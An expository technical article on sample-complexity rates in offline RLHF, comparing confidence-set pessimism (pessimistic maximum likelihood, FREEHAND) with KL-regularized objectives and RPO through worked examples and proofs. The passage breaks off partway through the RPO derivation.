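# Statistical rates in RLHF: confidence-set pessimism compared with KL-regularized objectives

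## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons, and two ways to score the result

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Engineers fit a reward model that predicts those marks, then adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher predicted rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) lists two ways RLHF differs from textbook reinforcement learning. The feedback consists of comparisons, since people find it easier to compare answers than to score one, and the objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

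Theorists have proved guarantees for two kinds of method when all the comparisons are collected before tuning begins, as they often are. A pessimistic method considers every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well and picks the model with the best worst-case performance across those functions. After n comparisons, its shortfall is of order 1/√n. A KL-regularized method maximizes estimated reward minus the KL penalty, and under some conditions its shortfall is of order 1/n. Constants aside, 10,000 comparisons would leave a shortfall of 1/100 under the first rate and 1/10,000 under the second, but the two theorems define shortfall differently.

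### Prompts, pairs and labels

The theory simplifies a conversation to a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one step per episode. A prompt x is drawn from a fixed distribution ρ, and the model produces one response a. The model is a policy π, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution π(·|x) over responses. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) defends this simplification by noting that annotators for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, ranked responses based on the current prompt alone.

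Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe a dataset of n comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt drawn from ρ, two responses to it drawn independently from the reference policy π_ref, and an annotator's label for which response is better. The reference policy is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The problem is "offline" because the dataset is fixed, so nobody can collect a label for a response that later turns out to matter.

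For the labels, nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a hidden true reward r(x, a), and the annotator prefers a to b with probability

P(a preferred to b | x) = e^r(x,a) / (e^r(x,a) + e^r(x,b)) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two responses of equal reward split the vote evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

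Only the difference in reward appears on the right-hand side, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every label probability unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish the shifted reward from the original. Papers fix the constant by convention. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao require the reward parameters to sum to zero, while Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, subtract the expected reward of a baseline policy. The ambiguity doesn't affect the choice between policies, because both policies face the same prompts and the constant cancels. The data do determine the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward would turn 73% majorities into 88% majorities. This gives a fixed meaning to the weight of a KL penalty set against the reward.

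Even within one prompt, the data may not determine every difference in reward. If annotators compared a with b and c with d, but never compared a response from one pair with a response from the other, the gap between a and c is unknown. Zhu and colleagues (2023) state that for a single prompt with unrelated responses, the comparisons must link all the responses into one connected graph. A reward model built on shared features can need fewer links, since comparing two responses also gives information about others that resemble them.

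### Where the fitted reward goes wrong

The usual way to estimate the reward is maximum likelihood, which chooses the function r̂ that makes the observed labels most probable. This works well when annotators have compared two responses many times, but it can go badly wrong when they have compared them only once. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

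There are three responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third once. Response 1 loses that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood pushes r̂(3) − r̂(1) to infinity, because that makes the only observation of the pair as probable as possible. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward then always gives response 3, whose true reward is 0. The 1,000 comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't prevent this, because they don't involve response 3.

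More data solves this problem if the distribution over which pairs get compared stays fixed. The same paper restates the classical result that maximum likelihood then converges to the true reward as n grows, but the estimate becomes reliable only after every pair has come up many times. In the paper's counterexample, the rare pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows, with a chance of 1/n per comparison. Then for any n above 500, the fitted reward predicts labels arbitrarily badly with probability at least 0.09. The rare pair turns up exactly once with probability about 0.37, and its only label is wrong with probability 0.27, so both happen with probability about 0.10. The construction is artificial, but it imitates a regime in which the number of comparisons is no larger than the number of things to learn about. That seems a fair picture of language, where almost any long response is one that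 nobody has labelled before.

The same problem can arise even when the estimate is bounded, as a four-response example in the 2023 paper shows. The true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between the two worst responses, and the last compares the second response with the third. That last label is wrong with probability 0.27. When that happens, the fitted model ranks one of the two bad responses first at least half the time, which loses about 1 in true reward. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 however large n is. This dataset is also deliberately unfavorable, because it includes the informative comparison only once.

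This phenomenon is more generally called overoptimization. In experiments that both of these papers cite, Gao and colleagues found that as a model optimizes against a learned reward, the true reward rises at first and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. Huang and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage, because the tuned model drifts toward responses that are scarce in the labelled data, where the reward model is least reliable. They argue that the algorithms waste information in the data, rather than that the data lack it, because the theory of offline reinforcement learning already contains methods that do better with equally patchy data.

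### Two values and two regrets

How much better depends on the score. The plainer of the two scores in use is the reward value,

J_0(π) = the average of r(x, a) when x comes from ρ and a comes from π(·|x).

The other is the regularized value,

J_η(π) = J_0(π) − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_ref),

in which KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)), again with a drawn from π. The penalty is zero when π equals π_ref and infinite when π uses a response that π_ref never produces. The number η > 0 is the inverse temperature. A small η means a heavy penalty. Many papers write β for the weight instead, so that β = 1/η.

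Both definitions use the true reward r, although in practice an algorithm has to maximize a version of J_η with the estimate r̂ in place of r. The penalty in J_η is part of the score, so it would apply even to a learner who knew r exactly.

The policy that maximizes J_η has a closed form, which this literature relies on constantly. Write

π*_η(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · e^(η·r(x,a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the sum of π_ref(a|x) · e^(η·r(x,a)) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the soft optimum. To see why it wins, take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x,a) = (1/η) · log(π*_η(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + (1/η) · log Z(x). Put that expression into J_η, and the terms containing π_ref cancel, leaving

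J_η(π) = (1/η) · E[log Z(x)] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π*_η).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*_η. So the soft optimum is the unique maximizer, and its value is the first term, as Liu and colleagues also state in a lemma. The free constant from the Bradley–Terry model also leaves the soft optimum unchanged, since adding it to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

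The soft optimum reweights the reference policy, multiplying the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. As η shrinks toward zero, π*_η approaches π_ref, and as η grows, π*_η concentrates on the best response.

Regret is the amount by which the value of a learned policy π̂ falls short of that of a comparator policy, and the values J_0 and J_η each have their own regret. Reward regret is J_0(comparator) − J_0(π̂), so it depends on the choice of comparator. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao use the policy that always gives the highest-reward response, but remark that any other policy would also work; Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues allow any comparator. Reward regret is negative if the learned policy beats the comparator. Regularized regret is J_η(π*_η) − J_η(π̂), with the soft optimum as comparator. By the last formula it equals (1/η) · KL(π̂‖π*_η),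 so it is never negative. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, and Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use regularized regret.

A theorem about an algorithm with a KL term can bound either regularized or unregularized regret. Liu and colleagues penalize divergence from π_ref while searching for a policy but judge the result by expected reward, J_0. In a remark contrasting their paper with earlier work that used the regularized value, they explain that this metric directly compares the learned policy's reward with that of any target policy.

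### Coverage

Every bound on either regret depends on how well the data cover the policies in question. For a policy π, define C(π) as the largest value of the ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over all prompts and responses. The reference policy has C = 1. A policy that always gives a response which π_ref produces one time in a million has C = 1,000,000, and the data contain almost no information about how good that policy is. Huang and colleagues average the ratio over the policy's own responses, while others take the largest value. Zhao, Ji and colleagues also use a quantity called D², which accounts for what the reward model can infer about one response from others.

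Single-policy coverage requires only that C be modest for the comparator. A guarantee under this condition is useful even when the data are poor, because the comparator can be the best policy that the data do cover. Huang and colleagues point out that the comparator can also be π_ref, in which case the guarantee implies that tuning never leaves the model much worse than it started.

All-policy coverage requires C to be modest for every policy the learner might output. If the learner can choose any policy, π_ref must give every response a decent probability, which no language model does. Methods that treat the fitted reward as accurate tend to need this coverage. They may choose the policy that the fitted reward overrates most, and if the data don't cover that policy, the failure in the three-response example can happen again.

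### From a rate to a number of comparisons

Papers state their results either as the regret after n comparisons or as the number of comparisons that brings the regret below a target ε, and either form can be converted to the other. A bound of A/√n falls to ε when n reaches (A/ε)², and a bound of B/n does so when n reaches B/ε. The number of comparisons therefore grows as 1/ε² at the slow rate and as 1/ε at the fast rate. If A and B are both 1, a regret of 0.01 takes 10,000 comparisons at the slow rate and 100 at the fast one, while a regret of 0.001 takes 1,000,000 and 1,000.

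The constants are rarely equal, though. The two bounds cross at n = (B/A)², so if B is a hundred times A, the "slow" bound is smaller for fewer than 10,000 comparisons. In these theorems, the constants depend on the coverage, the complexity of the reward class and, in the fast bound, η.

For reward regret, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that a pessimistic learner with d reward parameters achieves order √(d/n), and that no method can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor. For regularized regret, the 2024 paper by Zhao, Ye and colleagues claims the first sample size of order 1/ε, valid once ε is small enough. Earlier analyses of the same objective gave 1/ε². *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes a purely offline proof of the 1/n rate that required π_ref to cover all policies, and calls this assumption strong.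 Zhao, Ji and colleagues add pessimism and reach the same rate with single-policy coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a 1/ε sample size for problems with several decision steps.

### Two responses, two winners

Suppose one prompt has two possible responses, a good one with true reward 1 and a bad one with true reward 0. The reference policy gives the good response with probability 0.2 and the bad one with probability 0.8, and η = 2.

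The soft optimum multiplies each reference probability by e^(2·reward) and divides by the total, Z. The good response has weight 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478 and the bad one has weight 0.8, so Z = 2.278. The soft optimum therefore gives the good response with probability 1.478/2.278 ≈ 0.649. Its regularized value is ½ · log 2.278 ≈ 0.412. This matches the direct calculation from its reward value, 0.649, and its divergence from π_ref, 0.474, since 0.649 − ½ · 0.474 ≈ 0.412.

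The obvious alternative is a policy that always gives the good response. It earns the full reward of 1, but its divergence from π_ref is log(1/0.2) = log 5 ≈ 1.609. Subtracting half of that divergence, about 0.805, leaves a regularized value of only 0.195.

| Policy | Probability of the good response | J_0 | KL from π_ref | J_η | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
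| Soft optimum | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.474 | 0.412 | 3.24 |
| Always the good response | 1 | 1 | 1.609 | 0.195 | 5 |

Each policy does better on the objective it maximizes, and neither margin is small. The soft optimum has a regret of 0.351 in reward relative to the policy that is always right, which has a regret of 0.216 in regularized value relative to the soft optimum. On regularized value, the policy that is always right even scores slightly below the reference model, which gives the bad answer four times out of five. Estimation error plays no part in these differences, since both policies were computed from the true rewards.

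Whether that last comparison is absurd depends on what the penalty is for. Huang and colleagues describe it as a precaution meant to keep the policy from overfitting to an inaccurate reward model. On that view, J_0 is the goal and J_η is a means to it, so a learner who knew the true reward would not need the penalty. Someone else might value closeness to the reference model for its own sake, perhaps because it preserves abilities that the annotators' comparisons never tested. That person can take J_η as the goal and conclude that the policy that is always right moved too far from the reference model to gain its last 0.351 of reward.

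The fast rate, 1/n, is how quickly a learner approaches the middle row of the table, with distance measured by J_η. The slow rate, 1/√n, is how quickly a learner catches up in J_0 with any chosen comparator, including the bottom row. Because the two rates measure different things, 1/n is not necessarily better than 1/√n.

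## Exact pessimism: planning against the worst reward in a confidence set

In the three-response example, maximum likelihood failed because it selected one reward function and discarded others that fit the labels almost as well. The misleading label had probability 0.27 under the true reward, so the true reward's log-likelihood on that comparison was only 1.3 below the best possible value, which is weak evidence against it.

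Exact pessimism keeps every reward function that comes this close to the best fit and ranks policies by their lowest reward under any of these functions. A policy that always gives response 3 ranks low because some of these functions assign response 3 a much lower reward than response 1.

The main argument for the method is that its guarantee concerns the reward value J_0 and holds against any comparator policy that the data cover. If the data cover the policy that always gives the best response, the learner's value approaches that policy's value. The method doesn't require choosing an η or assuming that closeness to the reference model is valuable in itself.

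### An inequality in three steps

Write r* for the true reward and r for any candidate. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, measure each policy by its gain over the reference policy:

G(π; r) = the average of r under π − the average of r under π_ref.

Let S be the confidence set, and let W(π) be the smallest value of G(π; r) over all r in S. The pessimistic policy π̂ maximizes W. Suppose S contains r*, and let π_c be any comparator policy.

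1. G(π̂; r*) ≥ W(π̂), because r* is one of the functions over which W takes the minimum.
2. W(π̂) ≥ W(π_c), because π̂ maximizes W.
3. Therefore J_0(π_c) − J_0(π̂) = G(π_c; r*) − G(π̂; r*) ≤ G(π_c; r*) − W(π_c).

The right-hand side is the amount by which the worst function in S underestimates the comparator's gain. It is at most the width of S at π_c, which is the difference between the highest and lowest gains that functions in S assign to π_c. The bound does not depend on the learned policy. That policy may use responses that the data barely cover, but only if its worst-case gain is at least as high as the comparator's.

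For a greedy learner, which maximizes a single fitted reward r̂, the same subtraction leaves two errors: the amount by which r̂ underestimates the value of π_c and the amount by which it overestimates the value of π̂. Controlling the second error requires all-policy coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) makes the general point that a learner that optimizes lower confidence bounds loses value only by underestimating the optimal policy.

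This protection can mean passing up a better response. Suppose the data place the reward of response a between 0.5 and 0.6 and that of response b between 0.4 and 1. The pessimistic learner picks a and may forgo as much as 0.5, whereas picking b would have forgone at most 0.2. The same work includes a similar example, in which maximizing the worst-case return and minimizing the worst-case regret select different options. The loss is consistent with the inequality, since the width at b is 0.6.

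The inequality also explains the slow rate. With n noisy labels, a learner can estimate a reward difference to within about 1/√n. The width at the comparator is proportional to that error, and the regret can be as large as the width. A faster rate would require multiplying the error by a second small quantity, and none of the three steps introduces one.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

We still need to build a confidence set that contains the true reward and is narrow where the data are plentiful. Zhu and colleagues do this for linear rewards, r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a known vector of d features and θ is an unknown vector of weights. The features are usually the output of a pretrained language model without its last layer. They assume that every feature vector has length at most L and that θ has length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB.

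The learner first computes the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. Only the difference z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) between the features of the two responses affects a label, so this step is ordinary logistic regression on the n differences. Their second-moment matrix,

Σ = (1/n) · (z₁z₁ᵀ + … + z_n z_nᵀ),

records what the comparisons measured. If annotators often compared long answers with short ones but never polite answers with rude ones, Σ is large in the direction of length and zero in the direction of politeness.

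Next comes a bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ f, where f is of order (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

and ‖u‖_Σ means √(uᵀΣu). (When Σ has no inverse, the algorithm adds a multiple λ of the identity matrix, and a λ of order 1/n preserves the rate.) The proof compares a slope with a curvature. At the true θ*, the slope of the average log-likelihood consists entirely of label noise, and its size is of order √(d/n). Away from θ*, the log-likelihood bends downward with a curvature of at least γ in every direction that Σ measures. Since θ̂ fits at least as well as θ*, it can't lie further away than roughly the slope divided by the curvature.

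The constant γ can be tiny. The proof uses γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)), although the lemma as printed has LB in place of 2LB. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then 1/γ is about 9.5, and if they lie between −3 and 3, it is about 405. Large reward gaps are hard to measure because the higher-reward response wins nearly every time, with 99.3% of the votes at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6.

The confidence set is the ellipsoid of all θ with ‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ f. It is short in the directions that annotators often compared and long in the others. For a policy π, let m(π) be its average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector v. The lowest value of θ·m(π) over the ellipsoid then has a formula:

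θ̂·m(π) − f · ‖m(π)‖_Σ⁻¹.

The first term is the estimated reward, and the second is a penalty for uncertainty. The algorithm returns the policy that maximizes the difference.

The vector v shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, but it can greatly change the penalty. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them measures only the second feature. With v = 0, the penalty on the first response includes the unmeasured first feature and grows without limit as λ shrinks. With v = (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the norm in the penalty stays below 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

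The bound follows from the three steps. Both θ* and the least favorable θ lie within f of θ̂, so they lie within 2f of each other, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

J_0(π_c) − J_0(π̂) ≤ 2f · ‖m(π_c)‖_Σ⁻¹.

The last factor, the coverage term, is small when the comparisons measured the directions in which the comparator differs from v. It does not measure coverage of any other policy.

### FREEHAND: a set defined by likelihood

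Neural reward models are not linear in fixed features. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues could only prove an error bound with a term that doesn't shrink as n grows, and they left the problem open. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by giving up the ellipsoid. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, accepts any class of bounded reward functions that contains the true one. It keeps each function whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the best:

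S = {r in the class : log-likelihood of r ≥ log-likelihood of r̂ − ζ}.

The slack must be large enough that S contains the true function r*. For any one wrong function r, the likelihood ratio is the probability r gives to the observed labels divided by the probability r* gives them. Its average over random labels is exactly 1, because the true probabilities cancel and the probabilities under r sum to 1. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so the log-likelihood of r exceeds that of r* by more than log(1/δ) with probability at most δ. For a class of M functions, a slack of log(M/δ) is enough for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this slack is 9.9.

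For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace M with a bracketing number N, the number of pairs of upper and lower bounds needed to enclose every function's predictions to within 1/n. For linear rewards, log N is of order d log n, ignoring the dependence on the size of the features and weights, so the slack grows only logarithmically with n. A function that predicts labels wrongly on typical comparisons loses log-likelihood in proportion to n, so it soon leaves the set.

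The reward functions that remain in S predict labels well. On new pairs drawn from the same distribution as the data, the mean squared error of each function's predicted probabilities is of order log(N/δ)/n. Converting probabilities into reward differences multiplies the squared error by κ², where κ has the same role as 1/γ. It is about 5 if rewards range from 0 to 1 and about 150 if they range from 0 to 5. Taking the square root gives an error of order κ·√(log(N/δ)/n), again with κ to the first power.

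FREEHAND then maximizes the worst-case value of a policy after subtracting the average reward of a reference distribution, which gives G when that distribution is π_ref. Without the subtraction, the chosen policy could depend on arbitrary constants in the reward functions. Suppose S contains two functions, one rating responses a and b at 0.5 and 0.4, the other at 0.6 and 0.9. The worst cases are 0.5 for a and 0.4 for b, so the learner picks a. Adding 1 to both ratings in the first function changes no label probability, but the worst cases become 0.6 and 0.9, so the learner picks b. If the learner measures rewards relative to b, the worst case is −0.3 for a and 0 for b, so it picks b with or without the added constant.

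The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_0(π_c) − J_0(π̂) ≤ C_r · κ · √(c · log(N/δ)/n),

where c is a universal constant. The coefficient C_r measures how far a function in the class can misjudge the comparator's gain, per unit of typical error on the data. Zhan and colleagues show that C_r is at most √C when the reference distribution is one of the two that generated the responses. In the earlier example with a good and a bad response, C was 5 for the policy that is always right and 3.24 for the soft optimum. The square roots are 2.24 and 1.8, so catching up with the reward-maximizing policy costs only about a quarter more in this bound.

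If the comparator is π_ref itself, C_r is zero and so is the bound. Every function in S gives π_ref a gain of zero, so the policy with the highest worst-case gain has a worst-case gain of at least zero. As long as S contains the true reward function, tuning can't lower the model's true reward below that of π_ref. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the average reward of the reference distribution from samples, which adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/n).

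### Four responses and one wrong label

Zhu and colleagues built the four-response example described earlier to separate the greedy policy from the pessimistic one, and its features show why the two differ. The feature vectors for responses 1 to 4 are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The n − 1 comparisons of responses 1 and 2 measure the second weight, and the single comparison of responses 2 and 3 measures the first. The third weight doesn't affect any response's reward.

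If response 2 wins that single comparison, the fitted first weight is normally positive. Response 1 then outranks response 4, and response 2 outranks response 3, whatever the second weight is, so the greedy policy chooses response 1 or 2, both of which are bad. Further comparisons between responses 1 and 2 give no information about the first weight.

The theorem states a lower bound of 0.1 on the greedy policy's expected regret for every n > 1, but one step of the printed proof assumes n > 500 to show that responses 1 and 2 split their comparisons fairly evenly. The result doesn't need such an even split. The fitted first weight is positive unless response 1 wins more than about 80% of its comparisons with response 2, which is unlikely at any n large enough to matter, so the stated range holds.

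The pessimistic policy succeeds with the same data. With v = 0, response 3 has a worst-case value of zero. If the ellipsoid contains θ*, the worst-case values of responses 1 and 2 are no higher than their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, so the learner picks response 3 or 4 and loses at most 0.1. The penalty on response 4 shrinks as 1/√n, because the n − 1 comparisons measured the only feature in which it differs from response 3. Once the penalty is small enough, the learner switches to response 4 and loses nothing. The theorem's bound for this instance is of order log(1/δ)/√n.

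Response 4 never appears in the dataset, so its density ratio C is infinite, but its coverage term in the linear bound is close to 1.

### Which policies the learner can catch

That difference matters for language. Suppose a comparator picks each token of a 100-token answer with twice the probability that π_ref gives it. The ratio for the whole answer is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and no dataset is large enough to offset it. So if the rewards of different responses are unrelated, the guarantee of matching the reward-maximizing policy is meaningless for long answers. It becomes meaningful only when the reward class has structure, such as a modest number of features that common answers share with the best one.

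Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, show a limit on what assuming linear rewards can achieve. If the feature difference between some two responses to a prompt is not a linear combination of the compared feature differences, then there is a second weight vector, besides the true one, such that no algorithm's regret against the best response vanishes under both. This limit applies to pessimism too, but its guarantee still holds against comparators that the data cover, which is a weaker goal than finding the best response.

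| Result | Comparator | Coverage term | Reward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic maximum likelihood | The best response to each prompt; by a remark, any policy | ‖m(π_c)‖_Σ⁻¹ | At most order coverage · √(d/n)/γ |
| FREEHAND | Any target policy | C_r, at most √C | At most order C_r · κ · √(log N/n) |
| Greedy policy, four responses | The best response | About 1 | At least 0.1 in expectation |
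| Lower bound, linear rewards | The best response to each prompt | At most Λ | At least order Λ · √(d/n) for any method |

### Why no method beats 1/√n in the worst case

The last row of the table shows that a better proof could not remove the slow rate. Zhu and colleagues consider all linear problems in which the best policy's coverage term is at most Λ. When d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least of order dΛ², they construct features for which every algorithm has regret of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem in this family.

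The construction uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. Response 2 has a reward Δ above a base level. Response 1 has a reward either at the base level or 2Δ above it, chosen separately for each prompt. A learner who guesses wrong loses Δ on that prompt. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve response 1, so each prompt gets about 6n/(dΛ²) informative labels. No learner can reliably detect a gap much smaller than 1/√m from m labels. Δ can therefore be of order Λ√(d/n) without being reliably detectable, and any learner will guess wrong on a sizable share of the prompts in at least one version of the problem.

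The upper and lower bounds match in n, d and the coverage term only if γ is treated as a constant. They also differ slightly in form, since the upper bound holds with high probability and the lower bound is on an average. Chen and Tan calculate that converting the upper bound to a bound on the average changes its rate from 1/√n to √(log n/n), and their own algorithm removes the logarithm. They also obtain much faster rates that depend on the gap between the best response and the rest. In this worst-case construction, that gap shrinks as n grows.

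Zhan and colleagues prove a lower bound in terms of the density ratio, of order √((C − 1)/n) for large n, so FREEHAND's dependence on coverage is close to the best possible too. They also show that it is not enough for the data to cover each separate action at each step, a weaker condition that is common elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

In a two-token example, each token is A or B, and the data contain only the answers AB and BA. One possible reward function gives 1 for each A, and another gives 1 for each B. AB and BA have a reward of 1 under both functions, so the preference labels are random and can't show which function is correct. The best answer is AA under the first function and BB under the second, each with a reward of 2. Any policy's regrets under the two functions add up to 2, so its regret is at least 1 under one of them, even though the data contain both tokens in both positions.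 In this respect, preference labels on whole answers are less informative than rewards observed token by token.

### The computational objection

These bounds are stated in terms of the number of comparisons and don't account for computing time. Each candidate policy has its own least favorable reward, so the algorithm has to minimize over rewards inside a maximization over policies. The ellipsoidal confidence set gives the inner minimization a closed-form solution, but only for linear rewards with fixed features. Even then, the penalty applies to features averaged over all prompts, so the learner can't optimize its answers one prompt at a time.

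With a neural reward model, the reward functions that satisfy the likelihood constraint form an irregular region in a space of perhaps billions of parameters, and no formula gives the worst one. An approximate search may miss it, and then the score computed for a policy is too high. If that score exceeds the policy's true gain, the first step of the inequality fails.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network, and Zhan and colleagues call FREEHAND's planning step computationally hard in general. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that searching for the policy with the best pessimistic value is also intractable in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, so the difficulty isn't specific to preference data.

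Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that the earlier preference-based theory as a whole depends on confidence sets that nobody can compute. They propose a game between a policy and a model, which keeps a sample-size guarantee without constructing an explicit confidence set. They tested it on continuous control tasks, so the results are at best indirect evidence about language models.

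The usual remedy, which Zhan and colleagues also propose, is to replace the constraint on the reward with a penalty. InstructGPT's training already included a term that kept the policy close to the original model. Zhu and colleagues argue that this term kept the policy within the range of the data, so their analysis gives a theoretical reason for including it.

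## Relaxed max-min objectives that include a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues argue that a learner can keep the guarantee of pessimism without computing a confidence set. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), penalizes every reward function in the class according to how badly it fits the labels. Adding a KL penalty and exchanging the maximum with the minimum reduces the problem to a standard training loss plus one extra term. Their bound on reward regret has the slow rate, 1/√n.

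### A price instead of a boundary

Write L(r) for the average negative log-likelihood of the labels under r, which is low when r fits well. FREEHAND keeps a reward function if L(r) is close enough to its minimum and discards it otherwise. The idealized version of RPO instead chooses the policy π that maximizes

min over r of { w · [G(π; r) − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r) }.

As before, G(π; r) is a gain in average reward, but it is now measured against a baseline policy π_base that need not be π_ref. The weight w determines how strongly a bad fit is penalized. A reward function that lowers the policy's gain by g can replace the best-fitting one only if it raises L by less than w·g. A small w therefore restricts the minimum to functions that fit almost as well as the best one, and increasing w makes the learner more pessimistic.

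In the three-response example, one misleading label inflated the fitted reward of response 3. The true reward fits that label worse by 1.3, which adds about 0.0013 to the average over 1,001 comparisons. With w = 0.005, a fall in gain of more than 0.26 outweighs this increase. The gain of a policy that always gives response 3 would fall by far more than that under the true reward, so the minimum for this policy no longer occurs at the fitted reward.

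### The theorem and where its terms come from

Liu and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and R and that the class contains the true reward r*. Let N be the covering number of the class, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within 1/(6(1 + e^R)n). They set

w = √(24 · log(N/δ)/n) / (1 + e^R)² and 1/η = 1/√n.

Then, for any comparator π_c that the data cover, with probability at least 1 − δ,

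J_0(π_c) − J_0(π̂) ≤ [ (√6/4) · (1 + e^R)² · (C_r² + 1) · √log(N/δ) + KL(π_c‖π_ref) ] / √n.

The coefficient C_r is the one from FREEHAND's bound, with π_base as the reference distribution. Apart from the KL term, the regret is of order C_r² · √(log N/n) for a fixed reward range. Both penalty weights shrink as 1/√n, so η grows as √n and regularization toward π_ref weakens as n grows.

The three-step inequality for exact pessimism, applied to this objective, bounds the regret by the sum of two parts:

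- the largest value, over all r, of G(π_c; r*) − G(π_c; r) + (L(r*) − L(r))/w;
- (1/η) · [KL(π_c‖π_ref) − KL(π̂‖π_ref)].

In the first part, let Δ be the root-mean-square error of r's reward differences on the data distribution. The function r can misjudge the comparator's gain by at most C_r·Δ, but a wrong function also fits worse. With high probability, L(r*) − L(r) is at most 3·log(N/δ)/n − 2Δ²/(1 + e^R)⁴. The benefit of misjudging grows as Δ and its cost as Δ², so the total peaks at w · C_r² · (1 + e^R)⁴/8, plus 3·log(N/δ)/(wn). The first of these terms grows with w and the second shrinks, and the theorem's w balances them up to the factor C_r. (The printed proof leaves the factor 1/(1 + e^R)² out of w, but the stated bound requires it.)

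This also explains why the theorem has C_r² where FREEHAND's bound has C_r. Dividing w by C_r would restore the linear dependence, but C_r depends on the comparator and on the unknown true reward, so the learner can't tune w to it.

The comparator's KL divergence enters through the second part. The learner maximizes an objective with a KL penalty, but J_0 has no penalty, so the proof must account for the difference. It drops −KL(π̂‖π_ref), which can only lower the bound, and keeps the comparator's divergence. The 100-token comparator with a density ratio of about 10³⁰ has a KL divergence of 100 · log 2 ≈ 69, which adds 0.69 to the bound at n = 10,000. That is small next to the density ratio, but it matters if a structured reward class keeps C_r modest.

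In the earlier example with one good and one bad response, the policy that is always right has C_r² ≤ 5 and a KL divergence of 1.609 when π_base = π_ref. With R = 1, a class of 1,000 reward functions and δ = 0.05, the bound is about (160 + 1.6)/√n. At 10,000 comparisons it equals 1.6, which exceeds the largest possible regret, and it falls to 0.1 only at 2.6 million comparisons. The bound is this large partly because the proof is loose. The factor (1 + e^R)², which is 13.8 here, comes from a lower bound on the slope of σ, and the true minimum slope is e^R times larger. Using the true minimum, with w adjusted to match, would replace 13.8 by 5.1 and reduce the number of comparisons needed from 2.6 million to about 365,000.

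This argument does not depend on the KL term, which is included to make the method computable. If 1/η were zero, the last part of the bound would vanish and the rest would still hold.

### Exchanging the maximum and the minimum

As written, the objective still requires a search for the worst reward for each candidate policy. Liu and colleagues reverse the order, so that the minimum over rewards is on the outside and the maximum over policies is on the inside. For a fixed r, the soft optimum of r, written π_r, attains the inner maximum, (1/η) · E[log Z_r(x)], where Z_r(x) is its normalizing sum. What remains is a minimization over r alone:

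w · E[(1/η) · log Z_r(x) − r(x, a)] + L(r), with a drawn from π_base.

Now substitute the earlier formula for a reward in terms of its soft optimum. The log Z terms cancel both in the first part and in L, which depends only on reward differences. Dropping a constant that involves only π_ref and training the policy directly gives the RPO loss:

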